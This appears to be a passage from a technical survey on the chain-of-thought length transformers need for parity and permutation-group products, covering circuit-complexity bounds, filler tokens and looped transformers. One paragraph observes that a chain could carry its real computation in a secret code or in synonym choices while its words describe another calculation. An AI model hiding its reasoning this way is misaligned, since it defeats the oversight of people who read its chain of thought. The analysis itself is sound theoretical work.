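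Under hard attention, the word problem of every finite group with more than one element needs a chain of linear length. Let g be any element other than the identity, and let k be the smallest number of copies of g that combine to give the identity. If the input contains only g and the identity, the product depends on the number of g's modulo k. The same argument works for the two-element group, the rotations of a clock, S5 and A5. Solvability makes no difference here, although it matters a great deal for ordinary attention. A linear chain is also enough, because the researchers show that a hard-attention transformer can simulate a Turing machine with a chain proportional to the machine's running time. Parity and S5 therefore need chains of the same length, up to a constant factor.

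The strings u and v must have equal length because the position encodings already give the transformer the length of the input. For example, an automaton that flips on every symbol needs no chain because its state depends only on whether the length is even or odd.

The five-room example shows how this works when every input symbol is a swap and none means "do nothing". Let v be the swap of rooms 1 and 2 done twice, which changes nothing. Let u be the swap of rooms 1 and 2 followed by the swap of rooms 1 and 3, which moves the occupants of rooms 1, 2 and 3 to rooms 2, 3 and 1, respectively. Ana starts in room 1. After any sequence of u's and v's, we can tell from her final room the number of u's modulo 3. A hard-attention transformer needs a linear chain even if we only want to know where Ana ends up.

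### What trained transformers did

The researchers also trained small transformers, with two layers and two heads, on random strings of 1 to 500 bits. They used softmax attention because hard attention can't be trained efficiently. Some of the networks learned to write the parity after every bit, and others only every k-th parity. For the string 110101, the full chain is O E E O O E, which shortens to E O E with k = 2 and E E with k = 3.

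With k = 2 or 3, each step has to combine the last written parity with two or three new bits. The networks succeeded at all the input lengths when k was at most about 3. At 500 bits, k = 3 reduces the chain from 500 steps to about 167, and the number of tokens falls equally because each parity is one token.

This fits the theorem, which allows a constant saving but not a change in the rate of growth. But it is limited evidence about ordinary attention. All the networks were the same size and trained for 30,000 steps, and a larger network might manage a larger k. The experiment tried only chains of running parities and chains of filler, so it could not have found a short chain of another kind. Each network was trained and tested on a single input length, so the results don't show how well it would do on longer strings.

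To see whether large models had found a shorter chain, the researchers asked two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, for the parity of random strings of 10 to 70 bits. They kept only the chains that led to a correct answer and averaged their lengths. For both models, the average grew at least linearly with the length of the string. DeepSeek-R1 copied out every bit, counted the 1s and then checked whether the count was even.

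Newer models have long since replaced both. The test was weak even at the time, because the prompt told the models to calculate the parity manually, which encourages a long chain, and 70 bits is a short string. A shorter method could exist that neither model tried.

### Exact counts for a single layer

Amiri and colleagues' bound holds for any fixed number of layers but leaves the constant factor open. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) shows that the exact number of steps a one-layer hard-attention transformer needs to compute a function equals the function's rank. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced this measure in 1989 to study how hard decision trees are to learn.

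Their version of the definition uses a guessing game. In each turn, we make an ordered list of guesses about the input, such as "bit 1 is 0" or "bit 7 is 1", and someone who knows the input tells us which guess is the first correct one. The next list may depend on what we have learned so far. The rank of a function is the number of turns we need, in the worst case, to be sure of its value. AND has rank 1, because we can list "bit 1 is 0", "bit 2 is 0" and so on through all the bits. The output is 0 if any of these guesses is correct and 1 otherwise.

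A hard-attention head performs exactly one turn of this game. The latest token determines the score that the head would give to any symbol at any position. Sorting all the position-symbol pairs by score gives a list of guesses, and the head reads the first one that is true of the input. Conversely, Barceló and colleagues turn any strategy for the game into a transformer. Each token it writes names the point that the game has reached, and the feedforward network uses this token and the symbol just read to look up the next point. The vocabulary needs a token for every possible point in the game, and there may be a huge number of them, so the theorem counts steps without limiting how much information a single token can carry.

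Ehrenfeucht and Haussler originally defined rank using decision trees that test one bit at a time. A leaf has rank 0. At any other node, if the two branches have different ranks, the node takes the larger one, and if both have rank r, the node has rank r + 1. After a tree for parity tests its first bit, each branch still has to compute the parity of the other N − 1 bits, or its opposite. By induction, each branch has rank at least N − 1, so the whole tree has rank at least N. Testing the bits in order gives a tree of rank N, so the rank of parity is exactly N. A transformer with one layer and one head therefore has to generate N tokens for N bits, including the answer. The usual chain of running parities has this length, with the last parity as the answer.

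Barceló and colleagues extend the theorem to several heads by letting each turn use one list per head. With H heads, the transformer can read H new bits at every step, so it can compute parity in N/H steps, rounded up. It can't do better, because one head can replace H heads by taking H times as many steps.

In iterated composition, the input is a list of n numbers between 1 and n, and each number gives the next entry to visit. The task is to start at entry 1 and find the number reached after t lookups. With the list 4, 6, 1, 7, 2, 3, 5 and t = 3, entry 1 leads to 4, entry 4 to 7 and entry 7 to 5, so the answer is 5. A chain that writes "4, 7, 5" takes three steps. Barceló and colleagues prove that t steps are necessary for one head whenever n is greater than 2t, and for any fixed number of heads once the list is long enough.

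Several heads can divide up the bits in parity because the positions are known in advance, but in composition each entry determines which one to read next. To prove that more heads do not help, Barceló and colleagues give the first half of the list to Alice and the second half to Bob, and use lists in which each half always points into the other. If the transformer needed fewer than t steps, Alice and Bob could imitate it with t rounds of short messages, even if Bob had to speak first. But the starting entry is in Alice's half, and a theorem from communication complexity shows that in this situation they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n, which is more than the short messages can carry when the list is long.

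In this problem, the number of steps depends on how many lookups have to happen one after another. For t = 3, the chain takes three steps even if the list has a million entries. Each entry here is one token, however large the number. The proofs for rank apply only to one layer, and Barceló and colleagues describe extending them to more layers or to softmax attention as a challenge for future work.

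### Beyond hard attention

The linear lower bound for parity does not carry over as it stands to ordinary softmax attention. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a softmax transformer that computes parity on strings of any length without a chain. It has two layers, two heads per layer, and nine-dimensional vectors, regardless of string length.

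In the first layer, one head averages over all positions to find the proportion of 1s. The feedforward network then marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s, such as position 6 if the string has six 1s. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between their results shows whether the marked position is odd or even. Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

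The difference it relies on is only 2·tanh(c)/n<sup>2</sup> when the sequence, including one special start token, has an even length n. The constant c sets how strongly the heads are biased towards odd or even positions. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the difference is about 1.5 millionths. Chiang and Cholak show that layer normalisation can enlarge it, so that the network answers with high confidence. But when they tried to train transformers on parity, the networks failed to learn it.

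Amiri and colleagues explain this failure through sensitivity, using earlier work by Hahn and Rofin. When a function's average sensitivity grows linearly with input length, the weights that represent it lie in a very sharp minimum of the training loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Gradient descent rarely finds such a minimum on long inputs. A chain makes the minimum much less sharp because each step depends on only a few tokens. This is the main reason they think the hard-attention result matters for real language models. The sensitivity argument supports the claim that transformers need some chain for parity in practice, but it does not show how long the chain must be under softmax attention.

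The bound also concerns only the worst case. Some strings of each length require a long chain, but the bound doesn't determine how long the chain must be on average. For instance, Kraus and colleagues' log of parity changes is very short for a string with few 1s.

Amiri and colleagues leave open whether parity, or any of the other sensitive problems they studied, has a chain of sublinear length that transformers can express under some other formal model of attention and that real transformers can also learn. Chiang and Cholak's network already meets the first condition for parity. If no such chain exists, they suggest, language models may need external tools or a different architecture for these problems, including many in TC0.

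## Permutation products under ordinary attention: between logarithmic and linear

Under ordinary attention, which can average over many positions, solvable groups need no chain in principle. For A5 and S5, a chain of logarithmic length is too short if TC0 ≠ NC1, and a chain slightly shorter than linear is long enough. Known results leave the wide range of lengths in between open.

### Solvable groups

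Suppose three people live in rooms 1, 2 and 3, arranged in a circle. A "turn" moves everyone one room clockwise, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A "mirror" swaps the occupants of rooms 2 and 3. The order of the moves matters, and combining them can produce all six arrangements of the three people. But a mirror followed by a clockwise turn has the same effect as an anticlockwise turn followed by a mirror. So we can move all the mirrors to the end of a list of moves, as long as we reverse every turn that had an odd number of mirrors before it.

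In the list turn, mirror, turn, turn, mirror, the first turn stays clockwise, and the other two become anticlockwise because one mirror comes before them. The three turns add up to one anticlockwise turn and the two mirrors cancel, so Ana moves from room 1 to room 3.

A transformer can do this in two stages for a list of any length. In the first, attention counts the mirrors before each position, and the feedforward network works out whether the count is odd. In the second, attention adds up the turns, with their directions corrected according to whether that count is odd, and the feedforward network takes the remainder after division by three.

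Liu and colleagues proved that every solvable group, and every automaton whose updates involve only solvable groups, has a shortcut of this kind. Their proof uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks such an automaton into counters like these and memory units for updates that overwrite the state. The number of layers depends on the number of states, not the input length. However, the feedforward layers have to widen in proportion to the input length, and the proof's bound on their width is very large even for a few states. The theorem also gives no practical way to find the decomposition, although Liu and colleagues found that transformers learned shortcuts for a wide variety of automata through ordinary training.

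S5 is not solvable, so it has no such series of counting stages. Liu and colleagues proved that if any non-solvable automaton had a shortcut with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width, then TC0 would equal NC1.

### Why a logarithmic chain is too short

A constant number of chain steps doesn't help with A5 or S5, because each forward pass is a TC0 computation and a constant number of them in sequence is still in TC0.

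Merrill and Sabharwal's logarithmic-memory bound leaves open whether a chain of logarithmic length helps, though they knew of no concrete problem where it would. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove a tighter limit in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They credit the argument to a later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025).

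Suppose a transformer has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each element of A5, and it reads 1,000 elements and writes a chain of ten tokens. There are 60<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, possible chains. But if the transformer reads n elements and writes log<sub>2</sub> n tokens, the number of possible chains grows only as n<sup>5.9</sup>, which is polynomial, so a circuit of polynomial size can have a separate part for every possible chain.

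Each part of the circuit checks one candidate chain. For every token in the candidate, it computes the token the transformer would write after the input and the candidate's earlier tokens, and tests whether the two tokens match. Each check is a single forward pass, so it is in TC0, and the checks can run in parallel because the candidate already supplies the earlier tokens. Only the transformer's real chain passes every check, and the circuit reads the answer from it. Combining the results takes one layer of AND gates and one OR gate.

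A transformer whose chain stays within a constant multiple of log n tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, can therefore solve only problems in TC0. Gai and colleagues apply this to finding paths in graphs, but it also applies to products in A5 and S5, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1. The argument relies on the fixed vocabulary because, if the number of different tokens grew in proportion to n, there would be about n<sup>log n</sup> possible chains, too many for a circuit of polynomial size.

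The same method proves little about longer chains. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, cut a chain of (log n)<sup>2</sup> tokens into log n stretches of log n tokens. A circuit can check each stretch in constant depth, but it must check them one after another, so its total depth is proportional to log n. Circuits of that depth can compose permutations by the pairing method, so the argument does not rule out that a chain of (log n)<sup>2</sup> tokens is enough for S5.

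There is reason to doubt that a short chain for S5 exists. The first round of pairing turns a list of n elements into n/2 products, which must all be stored for the next round. A circuit holds them on its wires, but a chain has to write each one as a token, so the pairing method takes n − 1 tokens in total, no fewer than working from left to right. Xu and Sato show more generally that a chain can carry out a network of operations in a number of steps proportional to the network's size, while a looped transformer, which feeds all its output vectors back into itself, needs only as many rounds as the network is deep. This doesn't prove that a short chain for S5 is impossible, since a clever chain might not need to store the products.

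### Multiplying a block at every step

The usual upper bound is still a linear chain. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, gives the general result that a decoder with saturated attention can compute every linear-time function with O(n) chain steps. For a fixed group, reusing the argument against logarithmic chains gives a slightly better upper bound. This bound follows from published results by a short derivation but is not itself a published theorem.

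A constant-depth circuit can multiply log<sub>2</sub> n neighbouring elements of A5 by checking all possible lists of their running products at once. There are about n<sup>5.9</sup> such lists, and only one is consistent with the input, so its last entry is the product. For a block of (log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>2</sup> elements, one round reduces the block to log<sub>2</sub> n products, and a second round multiplies those. With k rounds, for any fixed k, a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can multiply a block of (log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>k</sup> elements.

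A transformer that can run any TC0 computation in one pass could therefore write the running product once per block. The chain would have about n/(log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>k</sup> steps for any fixed k, with one token per step, because a single token can represent any of the 60 elements.

Li and colleagues' equivalence between chains and circuits of TC0 gates provides such a transformer if its vectors may grow polynomially with n. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) provides another whose size stays fixed. It proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 when a polynomial number of blank tokens is appended to the input. In this version of TC0, one simple procedure must generate the circuits for all input lengths. The paper's model also uses saturated attention.

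With n<sup>2</sup> blanks, each can stand for one pair of input positions and store whether some statement is true of that pair. An attention head can then count the pairs that satisfy the statement, and so decide whether it holds for all, some or most of them. In the block construction, the transformer can use the blanks to compute every block's product from the input before the chain begins, and each chain step multiplies in one of these products. This reduces the number of steps but raises the total number of tokens well above n. The blanks add no serial work because they are fixed in advance, so the transformer can process them in parallel.

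These savings describe growth rates, not what a practical network could do. For a list of 65,536 elements, log<sub>2</sub> n is 16, and blocks of 256 elements would cut the chain to 256 steps, but each check of 16 elements would involve about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> candidates. The pairing method can multiply a block of 256 elements with a table of 3,600 entries, though it needs eight rounds. A real network with a fixed number of layers should therefore shorten the chain by a constant factor, equal to the number of elements it can multiply in one pass.

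If TC0 ≠ NC1, no constant multiple of log n tokens is enough for A5 and S5. For a transformer that can run any TC0 computation in one pass, n/(log n)<sup>k</sup> steps are enough. For about a million elements, log<sub>2</sub> n is 20 and, with k = 2, n/(log<sub>2</sub> n)<sup>2</sup> is about 2,600. How fast the required number of steps grows with n is an open problem.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Ceiling of a Task* that a log-precision transformer needs at least a constant multiple of n/log n steps for A5. If the conjecture covers all such transformers, it conflicts with the block derivation, whose n/(log n)<sup>2</sup> steps eventually fall below any constant multiple of n/log n. It could still be true of transformers with fixed width and no padding.

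### The ceiling of a task

All these bounds concern exact answers on every input. They leave open whether a transformer without a chain of thought could be right on most inputs, or at least more often than by guessing. To study this, He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit (a TC0 circuit that may use random bits) can reach on it.

For a fixed depth d and exponent s, the ceiling at input length n is the highest probability of a correct answer, on inputs drawn from a given distribution, among all circuits with depth at most d and size at most n<sup>s</sup>. Both d and s must stay fixed as n grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers. A transformer that runs for a constant number of passes is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling.

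The ceiling depends on which inputs are likely. If almost every list from A5 contains at most three elements other than the identity, a shallow circuit can find those elements by counting and then multiply them. The ceiling is then close to 1, even though no shallow circuit is right on every list if TC0 ≠ NC1. He and colleagues therefore mostly use lists in which every element is uniformly random.

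On such lists the ceiling is 1/60 for both A5 and S5, apart from a term that vanishes as n grows. This is chance for A5, which has 60 elements, but twice chance for S5, which has 120, because a shallow circuit can compute the sign of the product. A permutation's sign is even or odd, depending on the number of swaps that produce it. The product of a list is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd permutations, and majority gates can count those. The circuit then guesses among the 60 permutations with the right sign. In A5 every permutation is even, so knowing the sign doesn't help.

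### Why A5 reveals nothing else

The sign is useless in A5, and if the conjecture holds, shallow circuits cannot use any subtler clue either. This follows from a 2013 theorem by Miles and Viola, and He and colleagues also prove it directly. They show that if a shallow circuit gave the right product on random lists slightly more often than one time in 60, it could be used to build a shallow circuit that is right on every list, which the conjecture forbids.

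Let the list be g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>n</sub> with product y. Draw random elements h<sub>0</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub> and replace each g<sub>i</sub> with

h<sub>i−1</sub><sup>−1</sup> g<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>.

In the product of the new list, each h except the first and last cancels with its inverse, leaving h<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup> y h<sub>n</sub>. The new list is uniformly random whatever the original was, so the circuit has its usual small advantage on it. Multiplying the circuit's output by h<sub>0</sub> on the left and h<sub>n</sub><sup>−1</sup> on the right gives a guess for y.

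A single guess gives little information about y, so the construction repeats this polynomially many times in parallel and tallies the guesses. The distribution of guesses relative to y is the same for every list. The new circuit stores this distribution and looks for the value of y for which it best fits the tally.

This fails only if shifting the pattern by some non-identity element u leaves it unchanged. The random h<sub>0</sub> ensures that the pattern is then unchanged by shifts of the form huh<sup>−1</sup> for every h in the group. In A5 these elements generate the whole group, so the pattern would have to be flat, with each element getting 1/60 of the guesses, and the circuit would have no advantage. In S5, if u is even, they generate only A5. The pattern can then be flat among the even permutations and flat among the odd ones but differ between the two, which is the advantage that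 the sign provides.

The conjecture behind this is slightly stronger than TC0 ≠ NC1. It requires every shallow circuit family to fail on A5 at all sufficiently large lengths, not just at infinitely many. If we assume only TC0 ≠ NC1, the ceiling of 1/60 holds at infinitely many lengths.

### Necessity and depth

He and colleagues prove two theorems that connect the upper bound to the chain of thought. Both hold for any log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial-length context, however it was trained.

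The Necessity theorem applies when a transformer's chain is replaced, before it answers, with text that a shallow circuit can produce from the input alone, such as filler tokens, random tokens or a copy of the question. Accuracy after the replacement cannot exceed the ceiling, because the original chain no longer affects the answer. The answer comes from a shallow circuit followed by one forward pass, which together form another shallow circuit.

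The Depth theorem concerns a shallow circuit that tries to write the chain itself. For each input, we compare the probabilities that the circuit and the transformer give to any set of chains, and take the largest difference. The average of this over inputs is the imitation error, which is 0 if the two always produce the same distribution of chains and 1 if they never have a chain in common. The theorem states that

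accuracy of the transformer − ceiling ≤ imitation error.

This is because replacing the transformer's own chains with the circuit's lowers its accuracy by at most the imitation error. By the Necessity theorem, the resulting accuracy is no higher than the ceiling. If a transformer always solves A5, any shallow circuit's imitation of its chain must have an error of at least about 59/60.

The theorems need no unproven conjecture, but the value of the ceiling for A5 depends on one. The Depth theorem also implies that a chain of constant length cannot solve A5, because a shallow circuit could write such a chain. The theorem gives no growth rate, so a chain that grew very slowly would satisfy it.

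The theorems also don't require the chain to be legible or to describe the computation truthfully. If a transformer wrote its running products in a secret code for the 60 elements, the chain would be just as necessary. A chain could even encode the running product in its choice between synonyms while the words described some other calculation. He and colleagues also prove that a shallow circuit must be able to compute the answer from the input and the finished chain, but a human reader need not be able to follow that circuit.

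Whether a transformer needs a chain of thought is a separate question from whether the chain's tokens must be in order. He and colleagues construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly on A5. When the chain's tokens are shuffled, one still always answers correctly because it outputs the most frequent token, while the other falls to chance because it first checks that the chain has its usual form. A drop in accuracy after shuffling therefore shows how the transformer reads its chain, not whether the chain contains the answer.

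### What small transformers learned

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on uniformly random lists from four groups. The networks had two, four or eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Each group element was one token, and the chain contained the running product after every element, so a list of n elements took n steps and n tokens.

With this chain, the networks reached 1.000 accuracy on A5 at every length up to 128. With filler, random tokens or a fixed template in place of the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, against a chance level of 0.0167. The test used 10,000 lists, so sampling noise alone would move a chance-level score by about 0.0013 in either direction.

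The fall in accuracy matches the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the networks also fell to chance on solvable groups, where the accuracy ceiling is 1, and on lists of only eight elements, which some networks could multiply without a chain. The networks had learned to copy the answer from the end of the chain and had no other method without it. He and colleagues give this explanation for parity, where networks trained with a chain fell to about 0.5 when they lost it, although 15 of 18 networks trained without one reached at least 0.997.

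Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers trained four-layer networks on the chain for A5 with 32 elements, but stopped while the networks were still often wrong. They then continued training with three standard methods (GRPO, RLOO and PPO), rewarding only correct final answers. The networks scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 with it erased. An earlier attempt began with networks that were already perfect, so every answer earned the same reward and the networks did not change.

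To help the networks without a chain as much as possible, He and colleagues gave them the correct running product as a training target at every input position. The table compares the four-layer networks with the ceiling. Z60 is the group of rotations of a clock with 60 hours. A4 × Z5 pairs the 12 even permutations of four items with the rotations of a five-hour clock, and it is solvable but not commutative.

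| Group | Chance | Ceiling on long random lists | Accuracy without a chain, 128 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 |

On A4 × Z5, the networks learned the part of the product that counting alone determines, with an accuracy of at least 0.999, but guessed among the four remaining elements. A further counting stage would have identified the correct one, as with the turns and mirrors, but the networks did not learn this stage. On S5, all eight networks trained on products of 128 elements learned the sign, but only five of the eight trained on products of 64 clearly did.

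He and colleagues also measured how many elements a network can multiply in one pass. They define the tracked prefix as the longest initial part of the list in which the network predicts the running product at every position with at least 0.9 accuracy. On A5, the tracked prefix was about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. With two or four layers, it stayed about the same regardless of the list's length.

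Each doubling of the depth multiplied the length of the tracked prefix by a little under four. If every layer had paired products perfectly, the prefix would have grown faster, from 4 to 16 to 256. With three depths and a fixed amount of training, we cannot tell whether the slower growth reflects the architecture or the training. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* found in experiments that the depth needed to train transformers on regular languages closely matched the log n scaling that theory requires.

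### Chains that skip products

In another experiment on A5, He and colleagues shortened the chain by writing only every k-th running product. With k = 2, a list of 128 elements takes 64 steps of one token each, and each step must multiply the last written product by two new elements. They trained four-layer networks on lists of 16 to 128 elements, with three runs for each chain length. The full chain reached an accuracy of 1.000, while every shorter chain, including k = 2, stayed at chance.

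They present this as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but n/2 also grows with the input. None of their theorems rules out a chain of n/2 steps, and the block derivation shows that a sufficiently capable transformer can use far shorter chains. A four-layer network can also track about 30 elements in one pass, so it should easily be able to multiply three.

The likelier obstacle is training. When He and colleagues trained networks on the final answer alone, or with filler tokens in place of the chain, accuracy stayed at chance on all four groups, even on Z60 with eight elements, which the networks solved without a chain when they had a target at every position. A network trained to predict only the sign of an S5 product, a single bit, also stayed at chance on lists of 16 to 64 elements, even after 120,000 training steps. In these experiments the networks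 learned to combine several elements only when the training targets included the intermediate products, and a chain that skips products omits some of them.

The number of cases to learn also rises steeply with k. A step that multiplies the last product by one new element of A5 has 60 × 60 = 3,600 cases, and a step that takes two new elements has 216,000. For parity the corresponding numbers are only four and eight, which may be why Amiri and colleagues' networks could skip every second or third parity.

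None of these runs combined the shorter chain with a target at every input position, which would directly test whether training is the obstacle. If a four-layer network could use its full reach of about 30 elements at each step, it would need a chain of only four steps for a list of 120 elements.

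## Attempts to shorten the chain

A chain that composes 120 elements in four steps would do most of the multiplication in the layers of each pass instead of in the written tokens. Other methods move the work into blank tokens, a deeper network, layers that run repeatedly, or vectors that never become text. Comparing these methods requires separate counts of the tokens the model writes, the steps those tokens record, and the serial depth, which is the number of layers that run one after another before the answer. A chain of T passes through an L-layer network can reach a serial depth of T × L.

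A more compact notation, such as a single token for a whole arrangement or a log of the values that change, uses fewer tokens, but the number of steps still grows in proportion to the number of updates.

### Filler tokens

A filler token, such as a dot, has no task content, but the transformer still computes a vector at its position in every layer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a network can use these extra vectors. They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries.

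Twelve strings form 66 pairs. In one layer, each dot can compute the sum of one pair. In the next, it can test whether a third string brings that sum to zero, and the answer token then checks whether any dot's test succeeded. The network reached 100 percent accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps.

The network needed training data that mixed dot sequences with written chains listing the pair sums to learn this use of the dots. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier results did not work.

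This also explains why dots help little with state tracking. The 66 sums do not depend on one another, so one layer can compute them all, whereas each running product depends on the one before. Dots make the network wider but add no layers. A transformer with polynomially many dots stays within TC0, as it does with the blank tokens in the block construction, so dots cannot replace the chain for S5 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

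Parity is in TC0, so this argument does not rule out a short row of dots for parity. Amiri and colleagues proved that, under hard attention, the number of dots must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. The dots are the same for every input, so the transformer makes a single pass over a longer string. With polynomially many dots, AC0 circuits could simulate this pass under hard attention, but parity is not in AC0.

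An exponential number of dots is enough to compute parity. One construction assigns a dot to every input string with an odd number of 1s. The attention head at each dot gives the highest scores to positions where the input differs from the dot's string, so it reads a difference if there is one. In the next layer, the answer token looks for a dot that found no difference, which exists only if the input has an odd number of 1s. For 20 bits this takes 524,288 dots, while the written chain takes 20 tokens.

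The same researchers also trained small transformers with ordinary attention on parity, giving them dots in place of the written parities. The dots helped much less than the written parities, even when they far outnumbered the bits.

In 2023, researchers found that filler dots did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports small gains in two newer open-weight models. On a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3 to 35.6 percent. The gain appeared only if the filler came between the question and the answer, so that the extra positions could attend to the question. These problems have very few intermediate values, so the gains are little evidence about whether filler helps a model track a state through dozens of updates.

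### Removing the written steps during training

Another approach trains a model with a full chain of thought and then gradually removes the chain. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) called this stepwise internalization in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. For a multiplication such as 12 × 34, the model first learns to write every intermediate step and then the answer, 408. Each later training stage deletes more of the steps from the examples, until the model writes only the answer and has to do the intermediate computation inside its layers.

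*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version of this method for parity in which only k of the n input bits count and the network must discover which ones. No gradient-based method with limited precision can learn this from a polynomial number of answers alone. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) showed that a one-layer transformer can learn it if the training targets include intermediate parities.

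The chain follows the pairing method. With k = 16, it contains the parities of eight pairs, four groups of four, two groups of eight, and finally all 16 bits, for a total of 15 values. Removing one value at a time takes k − 1 stages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues propose Log-ICoT, which removes a whole level of the tree at each stage.

| Training stage | Values the network can still read | Levels it must compute internally |
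|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 15 | none |
| 2 | 7 | pairs |
| 3 | 3 | pairs, fours |
| 4 | only the final parity, as the target | pairs, fours, eights |

A separate layer computes each level of the tree. The network represents bits as 1 and −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. A position in the tree gives half of its attention to each of the two values below it, and their average is 1 or −1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. A fixed function then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which gives the product. The first layer does this for all eight pairs in parallel, the second for the four groups of four, and after four layers the last position holds the parity of all 16 bits.

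This replaces 15 passes with one pass through four layers, or log<sub>2</sub> k layers in general. The sequence stays the same length, because the network needs the k − 1 positions that held the chain, now filled with zeros, to hold the intermediate parities. These positions are a kind of filler, but Amiri and colleagues' theorem against filler does not apply because it concerns networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.

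Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that log<sub>2</sub> k gradient updates, each on a new batch of slightly more than n<sup>2</sup> examples, are enough to make the error exponentially small. They had to set much of the network by hand. Before training, attention averages many random bits to roughly 0, which the fixed function turns into −1 at almost every position, so later layers cannot tell the positions apart. To prevent this, they added gates that let each layer change only the positions of its own level. They also restricted which positions could attend to which, and rounded the attention weights to whole numbers after every update to keep finished layers from drifting. Training had to find which two values each position should combine.

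In the experiment, a four-layer network reached 100 percent validation accuracy on the problem with n = 30 and k = 16. Its attention maps showed each position attending to the two correct values. The experiment covered only this size, and a larger k would require a deeper network. The method has no result yet for S5, where the function that combines two values would have to be the group's multiplication table.

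Models do not reliably find such a compact arrangement with less help during training. Yao, Du and colleagues (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*) trained GPT-2-style models to chain two, three or four facts in a single pass. The models succeeded, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers grew linearly. Amiri and colleagues expect that training a model to write fewer and fewer steps will eventually hit the limits of the network's fixed depth.

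### The product tree

Extending the room example to eight swaps shows how the pairing method divides the work. After the original four (1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5), we swap 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. Each product in the table is a list of five numbers, the rooms where the people who started in rooms 1 to 5 end up.

| Round | Swaps combined | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 4 1 3 2 5 |
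| 1 | 3–4 | 1 2 4 5 3 |
| 1 | 5–6 | 3 5 1 4 2 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 4 3 2 1 5 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 5 1 4 2 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 2 5 4 1 3 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3 2 1 5 4 |

Ana began in room 1. The product of swaps 1–4 takes her to room 5, and the product of swaps 5–8 takes her from there to room 3, which is the first number in the last row. The tree uses 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 multiplications. Working from left to right also takes seven, because each swap after the first adds one multiplication.

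A tree allows several multiplications to happen in parallel but does not reduce their number. A written chain cannot take advantage of the parallelism because it has to write every product as a token. For 1,024 swaps, it writes 1,023 products whether it multiplies in a tree or in sequence, unless it multiplies whole blocks inside each pass.

A looped transformer avoids this bottleneck because it carries a vector for every input position into the next round, not just one token. In the example, the first round can store its four products in the vectors at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, the second can store its two products at positions 4 and 8, and the third can store the final product at position 8. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten.

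Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that, for any finite group and any list length n, a single transformer layer with two attention heads can compute the product of the list in ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. The layer's feedforward network has |G|<sup>2</sup> + 6⌈log<sub>2</sub> |G|⌉ hidden units, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For A5 this is 3,636 units, of which 3,600 correspond to the entries of the multiplication table.

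Liu and colleagues' earlier construction used a different layer for each round. Using the same layer each time is harder because a position has to look back one place in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. Since the weights are the same in every round, the vectors must encode how far the head should look.

The same paper also proves that a looped transformer can simulate m steps of any chain of thought from another transformer in m rounds, with m blank tokens added to the input. The steps no longer appear in the output, but they still run one after another. The saving for groups comes from composing the elements in a tree.

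Saunshi and colleagues trained networks on a related task instead of on groups. Each network had to follow a trail of 32 lookups through a sequence of 256 letters. A single layer scored 49.0 percent when used once and 99.5 percent when looped six times, close to the 99.6 percent of a network with six different layers. Six rounds would be too few if each performed one lookup, so the network must have learned to combine lookups. Their theory allows this, with a number of rounds that grows as the logarithm of the number of lookups.

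Xu and Sato show more generally that looped transformers with (log n)<sup>k</sup> rounds solve exactly the problems in TC<sup>k</sup>, the class of problems solved by circuits with majority gates and depth of order (log n)<sup>k</sup>. The case k = 1 covers every problem in NC1, including composition in S5.

### How much depth the tree takes in practice

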